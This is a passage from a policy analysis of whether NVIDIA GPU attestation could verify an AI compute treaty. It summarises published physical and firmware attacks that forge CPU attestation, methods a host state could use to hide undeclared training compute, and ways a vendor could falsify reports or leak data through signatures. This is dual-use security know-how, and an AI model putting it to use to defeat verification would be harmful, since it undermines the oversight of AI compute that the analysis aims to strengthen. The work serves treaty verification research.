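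The team also examined other data paths. The driver signs its commands to erase GPU memory, but the signal that the work is finished is unprotected, so a host could tamper with it. The start-up channel for another part of the driver has unprotected pointers that might direct the GPU to an attacker's commands, although the GPU should reject those because they lack a valid signature. The team couldn't assess the path that CUDA programs use because NVIDIA keeps that software closed. That path carries models, training data and the programs that process them, so the study did not examine the largest part of the traffic.

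Gu and colleagues don't report a reply from NVIDIA to their findings or a date for a fix. They noticed that newer drivers have two keys for the memory-erasing channel, one of which NVIDIA doesn't yet use, and they speculate that the unused key may later be used to encrypt the exposed commands.

None of these experiments produced a false measurement, a forged signature or a stolen GPU key. They did reveal minor flaws in a system that NVIDIA had adapted from older software, and a state could probably find more with the same methods and a larger staff.

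### Physical attacks on the CPU's memory

The cheapest published way to defeat an NVIDIA attestation leaves the GPU alone and attacks the CPU's memory. A CPU encrypts a confidential VM's data before they leave the chip for the memory modules. Current server CPUs do this deterministically. If k is the key, a the address and d the data, the memory module receives

c = E(k, a, d)

and the same data at the same address always give the same c until the key changes. An observer who can't decrypt c can still see when a value returns, and enough of these repetitions can reveal a secret such as a signing key.

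The observer needs a device called an interposer, which fits between a memory module and its slot. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks that use interposers, WireTap and Battering RAM, on Intel servers with older DDR4 memory. A third, TEE.fail, extended the method to DDR5, the type in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises what that attack needed and achieved.

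The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and the host state has both. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple tools, and they say a hobbyist could do the same.

The researchers used this equipment to extract the key that an Intel machine uses to certify its attestation keys. At the time, the machine had Intel's fully trusted status, "UpToDate". With the key, they could sign reports for confidential VMs that didn't exist. They also recovered signing keys from inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from a hostile hypervisor, but it has no effect on somebody who reads the memory bus.

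The researchers also attacked applications that used NVIDIA's confidential computing. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation for a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own, and it passed while the applications ran without any hardware protection. The keys they extracted came from the CPU, but attackers can use them to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing, as SecurityWeek reported.

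A fresh nonce wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to the other computer. The method CENSUS used to tie the two reports together wouldn't either, because it relies on the CPU's signature. In the running example, the host state could let its declared GPUs answer every challenge with genuine reports while it forged CPU reports describing an approved VM that wasn't running. The verifying state would find nothing wrong in its GPU inventory.

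A similar inventory of CPUs would make this harder. The host state could no longer use a key from a single server to attest for the whole site. At eight GPUs per server, it would have to repeat the extraction about 1,250 times, though it could reuse the equipment and would have years to do the work.

AMD confirms in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that the attack worked, but plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists the affected DDR5 platforms as its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in current CPUs. They record no response from NVIDIA.

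A proper fix would require new hardware. Intel's older protection for desktop chips defeated this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and the server version had to handle a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for reducing the damage from physical attacks, notes that Intel has discontinued the older version, partly because of its performance. It concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026.

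Some operators have begun to check that a CPU is in a known cloud data centre, or to accept only specific CPUs they know are in safe places. Both remedies require a site whose operator the user trusts. The verifying state has no such site unless the parties agree to put the servers in guarded enclosures.

Physical access isn't always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited weak access controls on the fuses to read a root secret. AMD derives attestation keys from this secret and the chip's firmware version, so somebody who has the secret can presumably also calculate the key for a fully patched version, and installing the patches would no longer restore trust in that chip.

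NVIDIA's GPUs also derive their attestation keys partly from a fused secret. Neither this study nor TEE.fail extracted such a secret from an NVIDIA GPU. If someone did, they could forge that GPU's reports to show any approved firmware from then on, and updating the firmware wouldn't prevent it.

### Links and memory in Hopper and Blackwell

Blackwell protects more of the traffic around the GPU than Hopper does, but sources disagree about how much more.

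| What an attacker might tap | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers |
| NVLink, between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted in recent software |
| GPU memory (HBM) | Not encrypted | Encrypted according to Chrapek and colleagues; not confirmed in NVIDIA's release notes |

As of driver 590, both generations still used bounce buffers on the link to the CPU, according to Gu and colleagues. A newer standard would encrypt this link in hardware and let the GPU read the VM's private memory directly. This would remove the bounce buffers and much of the exposed information that Gu and colleagues found. Both the CPU and the GPU must support the standard. Linux gained initial support for it in February 2026.

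Hopper's unencrypted NVLink traffic is a known physical weakness. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirmed that a physical attack could compromise this data, but added that an attacker might have trouble finding equipment to decode it because NVLink is proprietary. A government laboratory with thousands of working GPUs to study could probably build its own. As with the other leaks, reading the traffic would gain the host state little. Altering it might let the host change a computation after the GPUs had passed attestation, but no source discussed here demonstrates this.

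Early software for the B200 allowed only one GPU in each confidential VM, but Asad and Grunseid (2026) have since run eight together, using encrypted NVLink and driver 595, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for a confidential-computing company and took the security as given, so their results concern only speed. Confidential mode slowed finished models by about 1–3% in a well-configured system. It slowed training on eight GPUs by 10–13%, all because of encrypted traffic between the GPUs. The slowdown grew with NVLink traffic, as expected if the encryption was working. Their server had a Xeon 6 processor, which is on Intel's list of platforms that TEE.fail affects, so the newer GPU's better links don't remove the CPU-side weakness.

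It is less clear whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues state that the H100 doesn't encrypt its HBM and that the B100, another Blackwell model, does. They couldn't test a B100 because no cloud provider offered one in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid's introduction also describes data as encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what confidential mode encrypts at the B200's boundaries includes only links and commands.

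According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts data on the way to its external memory. The notes contain no such statement about the B200. A plausible reason is that the RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are on the circuit board, where a probe can reach them, while the B200's memory is inside the package. A verifying state should treat memory encryption on the B200 as unconfirmed until NVIDIA states it in writing.

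If memory stays readable, an attacker can also try to recover data from it after a reset. In a cold boot attack, the attacker cools the memory so that it keeps its contents. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) discusses these attacks for research prototypes without hardware support from the manufacturer. NVIDIA's GPUs wipe protected memory on reset, which should make the attack harder.

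The August 2025 notes also warn that an attacker with physical access could record encrypted traffic and try to break it or its key, particularly where the software can't replace keys during a session, as was then the case in Hopper's eight-GPU mode and on Blackwell. If a key encrypts N blocks of 16 bytes, the standard bound on an attacker's advantage in telling the result from random noise is about N²/2^129. At 10 gigabytes per second, roughly the rate Asad and Grunseid measured between the CPU and a B200, a year of continuous traffic gives N ≈ 2 × 10^16 and an advantage of about one in two million. Even added up over 10,000 GPUs, the advantage stays below 1%, and recovering a key is much harder than telling data from noise, so the host state would do better to attack the memory bus.

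### How far a state exceeds the intended adversary

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, distinguishes commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries. Ansari judges the gap between today's commercial attestation and a version that could resist states with physical access to be substantial but narrowing. The gap has narrowed for the link between GPUs, since Blackwell can encrypt traffic that Hopper leaves unencrypted. The evidence suggests it has widened for the CPU, because the published cost of forging the CPU's attestation reports fell below the price of a laptop between 2025 and 2026.

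An attacker with far fewer resources than a state can therefore defeat the CPU's part of the evidence. A verifying state should assume that the host can already forge this evidence on any Intel or AMD server it fully controls. That leaves no reliable remote evidence about the driver, the VM or the program the GPUs are running.

The GPU's own report has held up better. No one forged one in the studies discussed here, and a host that attacked only with software would have to get past secure boot, the register firewall and encrypted commands. But these studies mostly tested what a cloud operator could do. None of them involved opening the GPU's package, tampering with the chip's power supply while it handled its keys, or spending several years on one GPU model. A state could do all of this on undeclared GPUs, and it would have no reason to publish a success.

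The inventory of device identities would limit the damage from a single success, since a key taken from one GPU can only sign attestation reports as that GPU. A method that worked cheaply on every chip of the same design would remove this protection.

Ansari argues that a treaty needs hardware that shows when somebody has broken into it, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals, rather than hardware that nobody can break into. NVIDIA's attestation doesn't clearly meet even this lower standard. In the TEE.fail experiments, the Intel machine still had fully trusted status when the researchers took its key, so someone checking it remotely would have seen nothing unusual. To find an interposer on a memory slot, the verifying state would need inspectors who could open the server.

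## What a valid report says about compliance

Suppose the GPUs measure and sign correctly, NVIDIA's keys are safe, and the host state doesn't tamper with its machines. The verifying state sends nonces to all 10,000 GPUs and receives 10,000 valid results. It can conclude that the host has 10,000 genuine NVIDIA GPUs running firmware NVIDIA released. It still can't tell whether the host has kept the agreement, because the agreement limits what the GPUs compute, which the results don't show.

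### The 31 claims

Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's guide lists 31 claims for each GPU, in addition to an overall result. They fall into roughly six groups.

| Subject | Claims | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's reference files | 14 | Whether the checking software obtained, read and verified the files for the driver and VBIOS, and the status of their certificates |
| The report and the token | 7 | Signature, certificates, nonce and issuer |
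| Identity | 4 | The chip's model, generation and unique identifier, and the firmware's manufacturer |
| Versions | 2 | Driver and VBIOS |
| State | 3 | Matching measurements, secure boot and debug status |
| Connections | 1 | Links to NVSwitch chips (optional) |

Twenty-one of the 31 concern the checking process, and only ten describe the GPU.

The claims don't include the program or model being run, the number of operations or hours of use, or the customer's identity. Suppose one H100 at the site uses a declared model to answer questions from the public, a second trains a model that the agreement forbids, and a third has been idle since it arrived. If all three have the same firmware and settings, their attestation results will differ only in the identifiers of the chips and their links.

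NVIDIA couldn't solve this just by adding a 32nd claim to the token that NRAS returns, because NRAS works from the GPU's measurements. These don't cover the programs that do a customer's work, which are loaded onto the GPU later.

The verifying state can use the results to calculate an upper limit on the GPUs' computation. For example, 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second can perform at most about 3 × 10^26 operations in a year. This would help with an agreement that limited how many chips a site could have. It helps much less if the host may run finished models but not train new ones, since the same chips can do either.

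### Adding a claim about the workload

In confidential mode, the GPU gets all its work from the confidential VM, so software in the VM can record that work. Gloria Z suggests building on commercial AI services that already use confidential VMs to prove to customers that nobody can read their chats. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil have published designs for such services.

1. Experts from both states review the source code for a VM. It contains an operating system kernel, the GPU driver, a program that runs finished models, and a component that keeps a log. They compile the code and agree on the hash of the result.
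2. The host starts the VM, and the CPU measures it. The measurement includes the hash of a configuration file, which could list the permitted models.
3. The first program to run in the VM enforces the configuration file. It also requests and checks the GPU's report, then adds the outcome to the report that the CPU signs. This ties the GPU to that VM.
4. Before loading a model, the VM hashes its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and looks for the hash on the list.
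5. For each run, the logging component records the time, the resources used, and hashes of the model, the input and the output. At regular intervals it adds a summary to a log that reveals any later change.
6. The verifying state sends a nonce, checks the signed report against the agreed hash, and reads the log.

The verifying state can then treat each entry as the output of software that its own experts have reviewed. The log contains hashes, so it doesn't expose the host's models or data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call signed records of this kind workload certificates in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, and note that a limited version already exists as open-source software.

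A hash shows that the running VM was built from the reviewed code only if the experts can compile that code and get exactly the same file. Gloria Z notes that most software doesn't allow this, because details of the machine that compiles it end up in the compiled file. Developers often rely instead on a build service such as GitHub Actions to certify which code a file came from, but the verifying state would then have to trust that service too.

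The method also relies on the CPU's report, which a dishonest host could forge. Even an honest host's log must pass Gloria Z's three tests for any declaration about AI work: it must be accurate, it must be complete, and the work it describes must follow the rules.

### Are the declarations accurate?

An inaccurate declaration might name the wrong model or overstate the computing a job needed. For example, a host that declares 1,000 GPU-hours for a job that took 600 can use the other 400 for something else, and its declared total will still match the GPU-hours it used.

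A log written by reviewed software is much better evidence than the host's own account, but only if the measurement covers everything that affects how the software behaves. Programs often take instructions from outside their own files, such as options an operator sets at start-up. If one of these options turned off logging for certain users and the measurement didn't include it, the VM's hash would be the same with logging on or off. Trail of Bits, a security company that audited WhatsApp's design, heavily emphasized such gaps, and Gloria Z thinks they are perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail.

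A model's hash can also fail to identify the weights that the GPU uses. If the hashing method doesn't fix the order of the weights, two different models can share a hash without anyone breaking the hash function. If the software converts the weights to a less precise format as it loads them, a hash taken before the conversion doesn't cover the converted weights.

Large models raise a further problem because they run on many GPUs at once. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that only some of the GPUs in a training run may handle the input data. The others receive intermediate results, so a log from their servers couldn't show which data the model learned from. They list how to check a dataset in these conditions as an open research question.

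The verifying state can also test the log by repeating some of the work. If a fraction p of the entries is false and inspectors repeat k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of the entries are false, 300 repeats would find at least one false entry about 95% of the time. That figure is optimistic because it assumes a repeat always exposes a false entry, and running the same model twice doesn't always give exactly the same output.

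Repeating a job requires the actual model and data. Harack and colleagues would do this in a neutral data centre that the parties build and secure together. The host would send its data there encrypted, and the hashes it had already published would show whether these were the data it originally used. Neither state could see the other's secrets, and only the result of the test would leave the building.

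### Does the declared work follow the rules?

An accurate log can still record a violation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer who declares that it has released a model and hopes nobody notices that the release lacked a required approval.

How easily the verifying state can detect a violation from the log depends on the rule. If the agreement permits only certain finished models, the state can compare the hashes in the log with an approved list. But any change to a model gives it a new hash, so the host would need a new approval even to correct a small fault. If the agreement requires a safety filter, the reviewed software can send every input through the filter, and the VM's measurement is then evidence that it did.

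A rule about dangerous abilities is harder to check because a model's hash identifies the model but doesn't show what it can do, so somebody has to test it. Confidential computing could also help here by letting the verifying state run secret tests on a model whose weights it never sees. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, which makes privacy software. Baker and colleagues add that the host could limit the output to a pass or a fail, which leaves little room to smuggle out the model through a test.

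For some agreements, accuracy and conformity would be enough. If a state promises only to run a particular model with particular safeguards, for example, a signed log could be evidence that it did. But a promise not to train large models covers everything the host's chips do, so the verifying state also has to know about any chip activity missing from the log.

### How much computing is missing from the log?

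If a site has N GPUs that each perform r operations per second, and a fraction f of their capacity is undeclared, the time needed to reach a threshold T is

t = T / (f × N × r)

For MIRI's strict threshold of 10^24 operations, with 1% of the site's capacity undeclared, this gives

t = 10^24 / (0.01 × 10^4 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds

or about 116 days. Gloria Z, who gives this example, rounds it to about 100 days. Other fractions give the following times.

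| Undeclared capacity | Equivalent in whole GPUs | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 12 days |
| 1% | 100 | 116 days |
| 0.32% | 32 | About a year |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.2 years |

To rule out a secret training run of this size within a year, the verifying state would have to account for about 99.7% of the site's capacity. The estimate is rough, and real programs seldom keep a GPU at its full rate. At 40% of that rate, the same run on 1% of the site would take 290 days. A higher threshold also leaves more room for error. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which would take 1% of this site over three years.

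Using several sites could shorten the time again. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train one model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. On that assumption, ten sites like this one, each hiding 1%, could reach 10^24 operations in 12 days.

Attesting a VM doesn't reveal GPU capacity hidden this way, because the evidence covers only the VM, not the rest of the GPU's time. A host could hide capacity without forging a report or making a false log entry.

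1. At noon, the GPU is working for the approved VM, and its report is valid.
2. At midnight, the host shuts the VM down. The GPU resets and wipes its protected memory.
3. The host gives the GPU to a second VM, which runs a training program and keeps no log.
4. About 14 minutes later, roughly 1% of a day, the host starts the approved VM again.
5. At noon the next day, the GPU's report is valid again.

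No claim in NVIDIA's list records resets or hours of use, so the second report looks like the first. The host could also leave 100 GPUs outside the approved VMs all the time, which would be more practical for training. But the host would still have to produce a valid report from each GPU whenever the verifying state asked.

Unpredictable requests would make both methods riskier. Suppose each GPU received one request a day at a random time and had to answer from the approved VM within a minute. If all 10,000 GPUs spent 1% of the day outside that VM, about 100 would miss their request. Gloria Z also suggests asking a GPU for a quick calculation with the declared model's weights, which it could finish in time only if the weights were already in its memory. But missed requests can have innocent causes. If the agreement let 1% of the GPUs be out of order at any time, that allowance would cover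 100 GPUs, enough for the 116-day run.

Baker and colleagues therefore want workload certificates to be comprehensive, so that a host can't delete one or avoid making it. Their design would use secure boot to ensure that a chip always runs the software that makes the certificates. NVIDIA's secure boot restricts a GPU to NVIDIA's firmware, but that firmware doesn't make such certificates. The owner can also turn off confidential mode.

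Even perfect records from the declared GPUs would leave out chips that the host never declared. A hundred H100s in another building would fit in 13 ordinary servers and do as much work as the missing 1%. They would send no reports, and the reports from the declared site would stay valid. Location claims wouldn't reveal them either, since those also come only from chips that take part. Baker and colleagues propose looking for hidden chips in other ways, such as tracking chips from the factory to their destruction, rewarding whistleblowers and using national intelligence agencies.

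They also argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it. If inspectors had a 99% chance of catching a false log entry but a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the host would build the cluster. Improving the GPU's report further would then do little to help verify a limit on training until the verifying state had a better way to find undeclared chips.

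### What the proposals ask of existing GPUs

Current GPUs have some of the features that verification proposals need. Aarne's talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes today's attestation and confidential computing as a patchwork that engineers could extend to a whole data centre. Aarne would add physical security that outsiders can check, including tamper-evident cameras. He also calls for technical standards, because states can't make an agreement about this technology without a precise description of it. More detailed proposals differ in how much the chips must do.

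| Proposal | What it would use on existing GPUs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Confidential computing, to produce hashes that commit the host to its code and data | A neutral data centre, and inspection and constant monitoring of all the hardware involved |
| Baker and colleagues | Secure boot, helped by confidential computing, to produce workload certificates | Much stronger security features, and perhaps new chips |
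| O’Gara and colleagues | Secure boot and confidential computing, possibly extended through new firmware or drivers | Meters that measure the chip's activity, with signed readings |
| Ansari | Performance counters | Counters that the owner can't falsify |

The meters and counters would supply the missing information about how much a GPU has computed. In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip would record something like its clock cycles in a protected area and sign the total with its own key. The verifying state could then compare this total with the log, and work done for a second VM would make the two differ.

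According to Ansari, the H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses, and traffic to the CPU and other GPUs. But NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware's interfaces. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering and the weakest against a determined opponent. A firmware update might strengthen them without a new chip, but only NVIDIA could sign it.

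Ansari rates both workload attestation and on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that they are plausible but lack working prototypes. One reason given for the workload attestation rating, that confidential computing works on only one GPU at a time, is out of date because both Hopper and Blackwell now support eight GPUs in one confidential VM. The rating still seems fair for large training runs, which may use thousands of GPUs in hundreds of servers.

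Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation chips will be secure enough for a treaty. They argue in part that NVIDIA's GPUs have no region dedicated to security. That claim looks too strong for Hopper and Blackwell, where the FSP has much of that role. Their concern about the cost of hardware flaws is harder to answer. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. At the same price per chip, replacing the 10,000 at the site would cost $300 million.

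Estimates of how long this would take depend mostly on whether a proposal needs new chips. Harack and colleagues think confidential computing could start quickly because some leading chips already have it, but they want more research on how well it resists very sophisticated attacks. They expect new on-chip features to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. Separate monitoring devices, such as network taps, might take only several months of focused work.

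Ansari repeats an estimate by Aarne and others that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more years to become widespread. If development had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, metering would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari warns that the opportunity may not last much longer than that, because these plans depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips.

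## Who could falsify a report, and who has reason to believe it

A rival of the United States has no particular reason to assume that NVIDIA is honest, or that it could stay honest if the US government wanted it to lie. Commercial designs often make this assumption openly. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a way to run confidential work on strangers' servers. Users don't have to trust the servers' owners or the network, but they do have to trust NVIDIA's attestation to report a GPU's state correctly. *Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* (2022) seeks to minimize what a computer's owner has to trust, but the owner must still trust the vendor that certifies attestation reports.

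We assume that the US government can legally compel NVIDIA to use its keys as instructed and to keep quiet about it. *Certified Lies*, by Soghoian and Stamm, similarly assumes that a company that certifies websites can't refuse a court order.

### Four powers

NVIDIA could mislead a verifying state by certifying a key that doesn't belong to a genuine chip, signing firmware that misreports, publishing a reference value for altered firmware, or withholding or revoking its services.

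Certifying a false key would probably take the fewest people. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a key can in principle produce valid reports with any measurements, without having the chip. It could work like this:

1. Someone generates a device identity key on an ordinary computer.
2. NVIDIA's provisioner authority signs a certificate for the key, as it would for a new GPU.
3. A program uses the key to certify an attestation key, fills a report with the approved hashes and the day's nonce, and signs it.
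4. The checking software follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root and passes the report.

A government could certify false GPUs without NVIDIA knowing about each one. Soghoian and Stamm think a government would be more likely to demand an intermediate certificate from a website certificate authority than a false certificate for each site, because it could then issue as many false certificates as it liked without the company's further help. For GPUs, the equivalent would be a certificate for an additional provisioner authority that the government controls.

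A verifier couldn't detect the deception from the report alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, concludes that the technical design can't rule out this kind of collusion between a manufacturer and a spy agency, and that a false device might join a network undetected. A verifying state with a good inventory might still notice a GPU that appeared late, a known GPU whose public key had changed, or an unfamiliar provisioner certificate. Inspectors could also remove some of the site's GPUs and test them in their own computer, since a key that exists only in a program has no chip to test. If 100 of the 10,000 identities were false and the inspectors tested 100 at random, they would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one.

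That test would fail if NVIDIA had kept copies of genuine keys. The chip would answer correctly in the inspectors' computer, and at other times a program with the same key could answer for it while the chip did something else. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists among the assumptions behind current trusted hardware that nobody, including the manufacturer, knows the secret at the root of the chip's keys. An outsider can't confirm this by examining the chip, because a copy held elsewhere leaves no mark on it.

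NVIDIA's second power is to sign firmware that misreports, which would run on genuine GPUs and use their keys. If NVIDIA made a special version for one site, its hash would normally differ from the one that other customers see. NVIDIA could avoid this by hiding the misreporting function in the release that everybody runs, so that the approved hash would already be that of the dishonest firmware. The function could stay dormant until the GPU received a particular signed command.

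Researchers might find such a function by taking the released files apart, though NVIDIA's secrecy about its source code would slow them down. They would be less likely to find one in the hardware. Ansari considers a state inserting a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacture a more serious threat than a state physically attacking individual chips, because the backdoor would spread to a whole production run. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), before two states could both rely on the AI chips in a shared data centre, they would need confidence that no company in the supply chain, including NVIDIA, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker Micron, had introduced a vulnerability. It is unclear what would provide this confidence, and getting it might take years of joint work.

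The third power, publishing a reference value for altered firmware, leaves the best evidence if NVIDIA changes an existing file, because a state that archived the original can compare the two. Altered firmware would be harder to detect in a new version, because everyone expects an update to bring new hashes. The verifying state could compare its reference file with those that ordinary customers in other countries received. This would expose a file made specially for one site, but not a dishonest release that went to everyone.

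The fourth power disrupts checks without producing a false report. Withdrawing a service leaves the verifying state unable to complete its checks, and revoking certificates can make a compliant site fail them. An outsider would see the outage or revocation but could seldom tell the reason. Over time, the state could look for patterns, such as whether NVIDIA's outages tended to coincide with unusual power use at the site.

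### When American sites report to a rival

If the 10,000 GPUs are in the United States, the government that might breach the agreement can also compel NVIDIA, which vouches for the evidence. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a proposal for confidential AI audits, says users can have very high confidence in these systems if they trust that the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer lack sufficient incentive to collude against them. A rival state has little reason to believe that a U.S. manufacturer under government pressure would lack that incentive.

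Take a rule that the reports are able to show, such as a requirement that the site run only firmware both states have approved. Before seeing any reports, the rival thinks a breach is as likely as not. Suppose that a compliant site passes a round of checks 99% of the time, allowing for faults, and that a site in breach without help from NVIDIA passes 5% of the time. Let c be the probability that, if there is a breach, NVIDIA successfully conceals it. Then

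P(pass given a breach) = c + (1 − c) × 0.05

Bayes' rule gives the following results. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Probability that NVIDIA conceals a breach (c) | Probability of compliance after a clean result | Probability of a breach after an adverse result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 95% |

At c = 0.8, a clean result raises the rival's confidence only from 50% to 55%. An adverse result is still strong evidence, because neither NVIDIA nor the US government has an obvious reason to invent a violation at an American site. It would be much weaker evidence if faults were common. If the rival were certain that NVIDIA would conceal any breach, it would have to attribute an adverse result to a fault.

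The right value of c depends on who is cheating. A government that had decided to break the agreement would have a strong motive to enlist NVIDIA, so c could be very high. An American AI company that broke the rules without its government's knowledge would have no power to compel NVIDIA, so a clean report would be better evidence against this kind of cheating. The reports could therefore reassure a rival about disobedient companies, but they would be weak evidence of the US government's own intentions.

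### When a rival's sites report outward

If the GPUs are in the rival's territory, the main concern for the United States is that the host, which can already forge the CPU's part of the evidence, could physically tamper with the GPUs.

It still can't ignore NVIDIA altogether. According to *Research Directions*, a single malicious employee can compromise a component used in many products. The rival's intelligence service could try to recruit someone with access to the certificate authorities. If it succeeded, it could use a few false certificates instead of breaking into the chips.

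If the United States announced that the rival's site had failed its checks, the other parties to the agreement, unlike the United States, wouldn't know whether it had asked NVIDIA to falsify the result by revoking a certificate or removing a hash from a reference file. They would therefore find a report of failure less persuasive if it concerned the rival's site than if it concerned an American one, and a clean report more persuasive. The host could defend itself by keeping the raw reports and every reference file it had received, which would show whether the GPUs or NVIDIA's data had changed.

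The host state itself fears that the GPUs could be used to spy on it or could be shut down. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that China's regulators summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over concerns that its H20 chips can be tracked. NVIDIA denies in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs have backdoors or kill switches.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think it may be possible to write firmware that shuts down existing AI chips unless the manufacturer or a regulator occasionally authorises them to keep working. They propose this as a way to enforce promises about how the chips will be used, but the host state would see it as giving a foreign government control over its data centres. Ansari expects many states to find such power unacceptable if one party holds it, and thinks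 better engineering can't remove this political objection.

The host could refuse to install new firmware, but a treaty that kept raising the minimum version to include security fixes would in effect commit the host to running code that NVIDIA had not yet written.

The attestation report itself could be used to spy by carrying stolen data out of the building. An elliptic-curve signature depends on a random number that the signer chooses, and anyone who knows the private key can calculate that number from the signature and the message. If NVIDIA had kept copies of the private keys, dishonest firmware could replace the random number with encrypted data for NVIDIA to recover. The host would see only what looked like random numbers. With a 384-bit curve, this method could carry up to 48 bytes per report, or 480 kilobytes a day if all 10,000 GPUs reported daily. That is far too little for the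 weights of a large model but more than enough for encryption keys.

### Would the risk of exposure deter a false report?

One argument for trusting NVIDIA's reports is that the company would be ruined if anyone caught it falsifying one. This argument treats NVIDIA as what Aumann and Lindell, in the cryptography paper *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, call a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat in any way it can but doesn't want to be caught. They think this describes many businesses and governments better than the usual assumptions, under which a party either follows the rules or cheats regardless of the consequences.

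Let G be what a cheater gains, L the penalty if someone exposes it, and p the probability of exposure. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × L > G

If a government valued a secret training run at $100 billion and expected exposure to cost it $300 billion, the chance of detection, p, would have to exceed one third to deter it. A larger penalty can make up for a smaller chance of detection, but not if the government is certain it won't be caught.

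Aumann and Lindell call the guaranteed minimum chance of detecting cheating the deterrence factor, ε. In their example, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other picks one at random to open and inspect. A dishonest copy has an even chance of being opened, so ε = 1/2. With ten copies and nine of them opened, ε rises to 9/10. They also require that no honest party be accused of cheating.

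NVIDIA's attestation has no comparable way to detect cheating by NVIDIA. A report from a falsely certified key passes the same checks as a genuine one, so the reports by themselves give ε = 0 no matter how many the verifying state collects. Detection would have to come from inspections, leaks or outside research. The procedure also fails the second requirement, because ordinary hardware faults can make an honest site look guilty.

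NVIDIA has a lot to lose. According to Gizmodo, the company wrote that backdoors would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". But a rival such as China may have limited power to punish it. Fortune (2025) reported in August that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw China as a $50 billion opportunity. Two months later, Huang said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025). China therefore has few, if any, NVIDIA sales left to threaten, although it could still offer or refuse the company a return to the market.

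The US government has a say in that return too. Gizmodo also reported that NVIDIA agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China to resume those sales after a federal ban. The deal shows that NVIDIA will accept unusual terms from a government that controls its access to a market, though it isn't evidence that the company would falsify anything.

Customers elsewhere could impose a bigger penalty by leaving NVIDIA, but they might not. Soghoian and Stamm describe a similar threat in the market for website certificates, where a browser maker could destroy a certificate authority's business by no longer accepting its certificates. Yet browser makers seemed reluctant to do so, despite a long list of bad practices by the authorities. Companies that had built their data centres around NVIDIA's chips would find it harder to leave than a website owner who needs a new certificate.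 NVIDIA could also say that it had acted under a legal order, which would probably reduce the damage.

The larger difficulty is that the government would get the secret training run, while NVIDIA's shareholders would bear much of the loss. If the government can compel NVIDIA, the company's fear of ruin matters only to the extent that the government shares it. The US government would have some reason to share it, since a scandal would hurt a large American industry and give the rival grounds to leave the agreement. But it might accept that risk in a contest it considered vital to national security.

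It might also be harder to prove that a certificate is false for a GPU than for a website. Soghoian and Stamm note that a false website certificate is lasting evidence, because anyone with a copy can trace it to the authority that signed it. The website's real owner can also say that the certificate isn't theirs. A false GPU certificate has no real owner to disown it, so it looks like any other until somebody shows that the key exists outside a chip or that NVIDIA never made the GPU.

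### Insiders and researchers

People who took part in a deception might talk. Baker and colleagues say that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of a cheater's accomplices. If n people know the secret and each has an independent probability w of revealing it in any one year, the chance that it comes out within t years is

1 − (1 − w)^(n × t)

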